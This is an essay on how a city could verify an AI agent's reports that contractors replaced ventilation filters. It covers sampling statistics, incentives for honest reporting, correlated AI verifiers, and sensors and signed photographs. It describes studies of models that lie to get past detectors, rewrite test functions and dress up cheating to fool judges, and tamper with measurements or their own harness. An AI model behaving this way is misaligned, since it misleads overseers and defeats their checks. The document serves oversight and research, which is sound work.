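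The inspector opens the unit, reads the label, checks the fit and records the result somewhere the agent cannot write. *ConfGuard* (2026), a security design for AI agents that decide when machines need maintenance, keeps its checks and their settings outside the agent's software container. The settings need as much protection as the readings, because an agent that can change the pressure at which a filter counts as clogged still controls the result, even if it cannot change the pressure reading.

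The city keeps the photographs, the readings and the list of drawn units as well as the pass rate, because a later inspector may have a question that nobody thought of at the time. Outside chemists could challenge the A-Lab's claims only because the lab had published its measurements.

Finally, the city decides in advance what will happen if it finds a discrepancy. The contractor might have to return to the unit, and the city might withhold payment for that contractor's other units until an inspector has opened them all. In Gujarat, accurate readings did little where the regulator was unlikely to act on them. But if the rule is so harsh that one old filter halts the whole programme, anyone who can put an old filter back can shut the programme down. *ConfGuard* treats this as a second kind of attack, in which someone who cannot change the agent's decision sets off the alarm and stops the agent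 from doing useful work.

### How many units to open

Suppose a fraction *f* of the agent's claims is false and the inspector opens *n* units at random. Each visit has a chance of 1 − *f* of finding a true claim, so the chance of finding at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the claims are false, 59 visits give a 95% chance of finding at least one. That number assumes a very large number of units. With 400, the city needs only 55 visits, because the inspector never opens the same unit twice.

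If all 59 units have new filters, the city can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the claims are false, but not that all of them are true. If only four of the 400 filters were old, an inspector checking 59 would miss all four slightly more than half the time. If the inspector finds six old filters, the best estimate for the whole city is about 40, though the true number could plausibly be between 20 and 80.

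An inspector can also overlook a false claim. If the check catches only a share *s* of the false claims inspected, the formula uses *f* × *s* instead of *f*. An inspector who looks through a small hatch and notices only half of the bad filters needs 119 visits for the same 95%. Extra visits make up for random misses, but they don't help if the check always misses the same thing. For example, testing more Volkswagens on rollers would not have exposed the software.

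How the city samples the units also matters. Suppose the 400 units are in 40 buildings of ten, and one contractor skipped two buildings entirely. To save travel, the inspector could make 60 checks by opening every unit in six buildings, but the chance of visiting at least one skipped building would be only 28%. Opening two units in each of 30 buildings also takes 60 checks and raises the chance to 94%.

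### What a false report has to cost

Catching a false claim helps the city correct the record, but whether the agent makes fewer false claims next time depends on the rewards and penalties for making them. In training, these are scores that make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely.

Suppose the work has failed. A claim of success that the city believes earns *R*, an admission of failure earns *r*, and a falsehood that the city catches costs *L*. If *p* is the chance of catching it, lying earns (1 − *p*)*R* − *pL* on average. That is less than *r* when

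*p* > (*R* − *r*) / (*R* + *L*)

With *R* = 1, *r* = 0.2 and *L* = 1, the city has to catch more than 40% of false claims for honesty to earn more than lying. If *L* is 4, it has to catch more than 16%. If an admission earns nothing and a caught lie has no penalty, the threshold is 100%, so honesty never earns more. Many tests of agents work like this. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark gives a failed run the same score whether or not the agent admits the failure.

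The 59 visits reach any particular unit with a probability of about 15%, just below the 16% threshold. They would probably reveal a widespread problem, but they would not make lying about a single unit unprofitable unless *L* were at least 4.5. The city could increase the penalty by applying it to the whole report. An agent with 20 false rows would then face a 96% chance of losing everything, though an agent with one false row would still face only a 15% chance.

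Raising *r*, the reward for admitting failure, also lowers the threshold. But if *r* is too close to *R*, an agent with a hard job does best by giving up at once.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested incentives of this kind. They trained a model to answer questions such as a finance chief's inquiry about a recent incident described in the model's company notes. A lie detector examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth scored 1 and a detected lie scored −1. With these scores, honesty should do better on average once the detector catches more than a third of the lies. However, models that practised on their own answers mostly lied unless the detector caught at least 70 to 75%.

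The comparison is rough, because the rewards reached the model indirectly, through a second model trained on labelled pairs of answers. But there is good reason to expect a gap, because the formula assumes that every lie is equally likely to be caught, whereas a model that tries many answers can learn which lies get through. Models trained only on a fixed set of answers, which had less chance to explore, lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors. An overseer should therefore aim well above the calculated threshold and look for kinds of lies that its check never catches.

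### Verifiers that share the agent's errors

A city could try to replace some visits with a second AI model that examines the contractors' photographs. If the agent and the second model each miss 20% of the bad photographs, only 4% will get past both, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. If they miss the same photographs, the second model won't catch any that the agent missed.

Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred at random would pick the same one a third of the time. In fact, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time. Overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even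 those from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it would have made the same ones.

These findings came from quiz questions and mostly older models, but later work points the same way. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the two tended to be wrong on the same cases. Paying for each vendor's better model did not remove the overlap.

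Choosing a verifier from another company is still sensible, but it adds only a little independence. The city would do better to measure how often the two models make the same mistakes. It could photograph 50 units whose condition it knows, including some with old filters and some with a new filter still in its box, and see which photographs the agent, the second model or both misjudge. A pressure gauge or a person inspecting the unit will also make mistakes, but probably different ones from the models.

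### Training on the check

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied what a model learns when a judge's verdicts affect its training. The researchers trained a small model on programming problems, where it could cheat by rewriting the function that tested its answers. They had an AI judge look for cheating and penalised the model whenever the judge found it.

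In most runs the model learned to cheat anyway, and its cheating came to look more legitimate. The share of cheating answers with a block of explanation after the code was 5% without the judge and 29% with it. Such explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss the cheating.

Wong and colleagues also trained the model against artificial judges that knew the truth but gave a wrong verdict at random in 10% or 30% of cases. These judges did at least as well as real judges that were equally or more accurate before training began. A model cannot learn to exploit errors that follow no pattern. This favours random visits over more accurate inspections that always check the same thing.

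A held-out check shows whether the agent has learned to do the job or only to satisfy the judge used in training. But keeping a second AI judge out of training may not be enough. In runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three AI judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%, because the tricks that worked on the training judge also worked on them. Inspecting the filter in the equipment room is a better held-out check, because a persuasive caption does not change the filter's condition.

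This conflicts with the advice to act on discrepancies, since a result that leads to a penalty is no longer held out. The city can divide its visits and count most of them towards payment and training. For the rest, it sends someone to replace any old filter but does not pass the result to whoever trains the agent. If the agent looks much more honest in the first group than in the second, it has probably learned to satisfy the check. The city should also be careful about using the held-out visits to choose between competing agents, because picking the best scorer year after year has the same effect as training, only more slowly.

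### Sensors that an agent can influence

Some cities would rather install a pressure sensor in each unit than send inspectors. A clogged filter resists the air, so the pressure drops more across it, but the drop also depends on how fast the air is moving. If an agent that controls the building's fans slowed them down, a clogged filter would give the same reading as a clean one. The agent would not have touched the sensor, and might have slowed the fans only to save electricity. The remedy is to record the airflow along with the pressure, and to take the reading at a fan speed that the city sets.

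*Measurement tampering* is when an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a bad result look good. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of examples for testing ways to detect it. In one, short programs describe a vault that holds a diamond. The three measurements are the shine of the contents, their hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in a printed description. A program can replace the diamond with a hard rock and rewrite the other two measurements so that all three still look right.

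The detection methods start from a model that has learned to predict the measurements. To predict them well, the model may have to represent internally whether the diamond is there and whether someone has interfered. The researchers tried to extract that information using simple examples in which they knew no tampering had occurred. One method looked for cases where the measurements disagreed, since an incomplete attempt at tampering often leaves one measurement unchanged. The methods beat simple alternatives on most of the four sets, but none was as good as a detector trained on the true answers.

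Progress since then has been uneven. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many ways of flagging unusual activity inside models. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The problem may also grow as agents rewrite their own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that these agents can carry a corrupted measurement into the next version of their software, where further changes build on it. A city could reduce that risk by keeping its own copy of the program that turns readings into reports and comparing it with the agent's copy before each job.

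Since detection from inside the model is unreliable, the city needs sensors that are hard to influence and an occasional comparison with a better instrument. Arms inspectors have a similar problem with radiation detectors that they leave in another country's hands. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) describes running the same random series of settings on the remote detector and on a reference unit that has never left the inspector's laboratory. Even untampered detectors differ slightly because of manufacturing and wear, but the method still detected a representative tampering attempt. In the city's simpler version, an inspector carries a gauge that the agent has no connection to and compares its readings with those of the installed gauge.

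### Photographs and signatures

In April 2026, a resident of Jakarta complained through the city's app, JAKI, about cars parked illegally on a residential street. According to The Jakarta Post's *East Jakarta officials under fire for using AI image in addressing complaint* (2026), the official reply contained two pictures. One showed a maintenance worker beside a row of parked cars, and the other showed the same street without the cars. A motorcyclist in the background was in exactly the same position in both pictures, and the resident could see that the cars were still on the street.

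Jakarta's governor told the city's inspectorate to find those responsible (Suciati, 2026, *Pramono Orders Inspection Over AI-Manipulated Reports on JAKI App*). The city also reprimanded local officials, reopened the complaint and prohibited AI-generated proof (Indonesian National Police, 2026, *Jakarta City Hall Reprimands Kalisari Officials Over AI-Generated Evidence*). The ban gives the city grounds for punishment, but someone still has to notice the fake. In this case, the one person who could see the street and had a reason to object noticed it. Fake proof of work on a ventilation filter would be harder to catch this way, because people who work under the unit rarely know what its filter looks like.

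One technical defence against fakes is signed capture. The camera holds a secret key and a certificate that authenticates it. When the camera takes a picture, it computes a short code from the image data and signs the code with the key. Changing even one pixel changes the code, so the signature no longer matches. A verifier's software checks that the signature matches and that the certificate came from an approved authority. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes a widely used standard, keeps a list of such authorities. Its standard also uses trusted time-stamps, so that withdrawing a certificate can cancel the signatures from a particular period and leave the others valid.

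Signed capture can still certify a fake photo. Nikon let owners of its Z6 III camera load a certificate for signing their photos. In 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, used a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane (PetaPixel, *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, 2025). Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued and paused the service (Digital Camera World, *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*), but some other verification sites still accepted the falsified images (heise online, *Photo news*). A city that relies on signatures therefore has to make sure that its own software checks for revoked certificates.

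A perfect signature would show only that a certain camera recorded a certain scene, and that scene could be a printed photograph or a screen. This kind of deception has occurred in India's rural employment scheme, which requires supervisors to record workers' attendance with photographs in an app. In July 2025 the responsible ministry acknowledged that people had uploaded photographs of photographs, along with irrelevant images, according to The Wire's *Two Photos or No Pay*. The ministry told the states to set up teams to check the uploads by hand every day (Down To Earth, *Rural ministry backtracks on digital first attendance system for MGNREGS workers*).

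The city can make faking harder without spending much. It could text the contractor a random code at an unpredictable time and ask them to write it on the filter frame in a particular unit, then send a signed photograph within ten minutes. An old photograph won't show the code, and editing one to add it would invalidate the signature. A contractor could still carry one good filter from unit to unit, unless the numbered labels tear when removed. With these checks, photographs can settle many ordinary doubts, and the city can send its inspector to the units where doubts remain.

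### Visits, logs and admissions

So far the procedure has relied on measuring the outcome. The city could instead read the agent's records, or ask the agent's developer to train it to admit failure. The table compares the three approaches for some of the ways a report on the filters can be false.

| What happened | Visit to the unit | Reading the agent's log | Agent trained to admit failure |
|---|---|---|---|
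| A contractor never replied, and the agent filled in the row anyway | Reveals it, if the draw includes the unit | Reveals it for every unit | May admit it |
| The contractor photographed a new filter in its box and left the old one in place | Reveals it, if the draw includes the unit | Shows nothing wrong | Cannot admit what it does not know |
| The agent slowed the fans to improve the readings | Reveals the dirty filter, if the draw includes the unit | Reveals it, if the log includes the fan settings | May admit it |
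| Another contract would have replaced the filter anyway | Shows nothing wrong | Reveals it only if the log includes that contract | May admit it, if it knows about the contract |

Reading records is the cheapest way to cover all 400 units. In *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, the US standards agency NIST describes its tools for comparing each factual claim in an agent's output with trusted documents. The tools check whether the source supports the claim, whether the agent left out part of the source's content, and whether the evidence is strong enough. The city could use such tools to match 400 rows with 400 invoices. But because they only compare text, they would not catch a false claim backed by a false invoice.

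Models also write out reasoning as they work, which can reveal an intention to cheat. *Breaking Bad* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a monitor can catch some cheating by reading this reasoning, but that the reasoning does not always reflect what drives the model. Monitors that read a model's internal activations do not depend on what it writes. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested one such monitor on three model families, and its accuracy varied between them. The researchers measured accuracy against another model's judgments of the answers, so the scores may hide errors that the monitor and that model shared.

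AI judges that read whole transcripts have done poorly at spotting false claims of success, so Advani recommends using lightweight trained detectors to decide which cases people should review. Records of physical work are probably best used the same way, to choose suspicious units for some of the visits. The visits chosen at random can cover fraud that leaves no sign in the log.

Training agents to admit failure is attractive because an honest agent would report problems that no inspector thought to look for. In late 2025, OpenAI published work on "confessions", in which a model gives a separate account of its own conduct. Training rewards the model for the honesty of that account, so that it does not have to trade honesty against success in the task.

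Ordinary training does not reliably produce that honesty. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran the same training procedure 20 times on a small model that solved arithmetic puzzles. The model initially tended to report its failures, and the training rewarded only correct answers. Across the 20 runs, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34 and 49%, but the share of failures the model reported ranged from 26 to 90%. Tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic were enough to change the course of training.

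The researchers reduced this variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers. This made the small model somewhat worse at the puzzles and a larger model slightly better. In another test, a polite phrase that the model had no particular reason to use appeared anywhere from never to 90% of the time after retraining. When the researchers tied the phrase to an explicit rule, 19 of 20 retrained models followed the rule perfectly. They did not test confessions, but admissions may also become steadier if training specifies exactly when the model should make them.

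Two problems would remain for physical work. An agent can admit only the failures it knows about, and a contractor can hide a failure from it with a convincing photograph. The trainer also has to know when the agent has failed in order to reward an honest admission. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic puzzle at once, but someone has to open the unit to check a filter. Training for honesty therefore depends on a supply of measured outcomes, and held-out visits are still needed to test whether the training worked.

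### Where the comparison with firms breaks down

The AI agent is the only new part of the chain. The contractors are ordinary firms with the same temptations as a factory in Gujarat or a landlord in Washington, so evidence from those cases applies to them directly.

In some ways the agent is harder to oversee. It has no money to lose, so a fine affects it only if its developer or operator changes it in response. A firm's record helps predict its future conduct because its people and habits persist, but an agent's developer can replace the model overnight. The results of Feng and colleagues suggest that a retrained model may solve as many problems as before but report far fewer of its failures. A city should therefore treat a new version as a new contractor and return to the full number of visits. Mistakes can also spread further. If 50 cities use the same model, it may misjudge the same kind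 of photograph in all of them, whereas one Gujarat auditor's invented readings did not automatically lead other firms to invent theirs. Cities that share a model would learn faster by pooling the results of their visits.

In other ways the agent is easier to oversee than a firm. The city can record everything the agent does on a server it cannot reach, so it cannot delete those records the way people at Volkswagen deleted thousands of documents. The city can also run experiments that no regulator could run on a firm. It can give the agent the same simulated job a hundred times, with a contractor who cheats in half of them, and count the false reports. The results may not carry over to real jobs, especially if the agent can tell the two apart, so the city should compare them with what its inspectors find. A few lines of instruction sometimes improve an agent's behaviour too, as they did when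 Guo and colleagues told models to report anything that went wrong.

### Is it worth the cost?

A city can check an agent's claims by visiting a random sample of sites. If it had to visit every site, it might as well manage the work itself. The number of visits needed hardly depends on the size of the job. If 5% of claims are false, 59 random visits will probably be enough to find at least one false claim, whether the job covers 400 filters or 40,000. If a city marked 20,000 residents' complaints as resolved each month, 59 visits would cover less than 0.3% of them.

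For a single job, checking can cost about as much as the missed work. Suppose that each filter change costs the city $60 and that 20 of the 400 changes never happened, so the city has lost $1,200. If each of 59 visits takes half an hour and an inspector costs $40 an hour, the check costs about the same. Refunds alone would not cover the visits, especially since the sample will include only about three of the 20 old filters. The visits are worthwhile if dirty filters harm people's health, if a discrepancy leads the city to reopen all of a contractor's work, or if the city plans to give the agent a hundred more jobs based on its reports.

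The city can also spread its checks across jobs and years. If 5% of claims are false, 14 visits on one job have only about an even chance of finding a false claim, but 14 visits on each of four similar jobs have a 94% chance of finding at least one. The crew that changes the filters next year, which must come from a different contractor, could note the label and date on each filter it removes. This would check this year's claims at almost no cost, though too late to withhold payment.

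The objection is strongest for small, scattered jobs. If the claim is false for one of ten filters, the inspector would have to open all ten to have a 95% chance of finding it. When an agent pays a stranger a few dollars to water a tree, a visit isn't worth the fare. It makes sense to accept a photograph, keep the payment small and expect that some trees will not be watered. If a job is small but important, such as fitting one smoke alarm in a nursery, the overseer should pay for the visit and count it as part of the price of the work.
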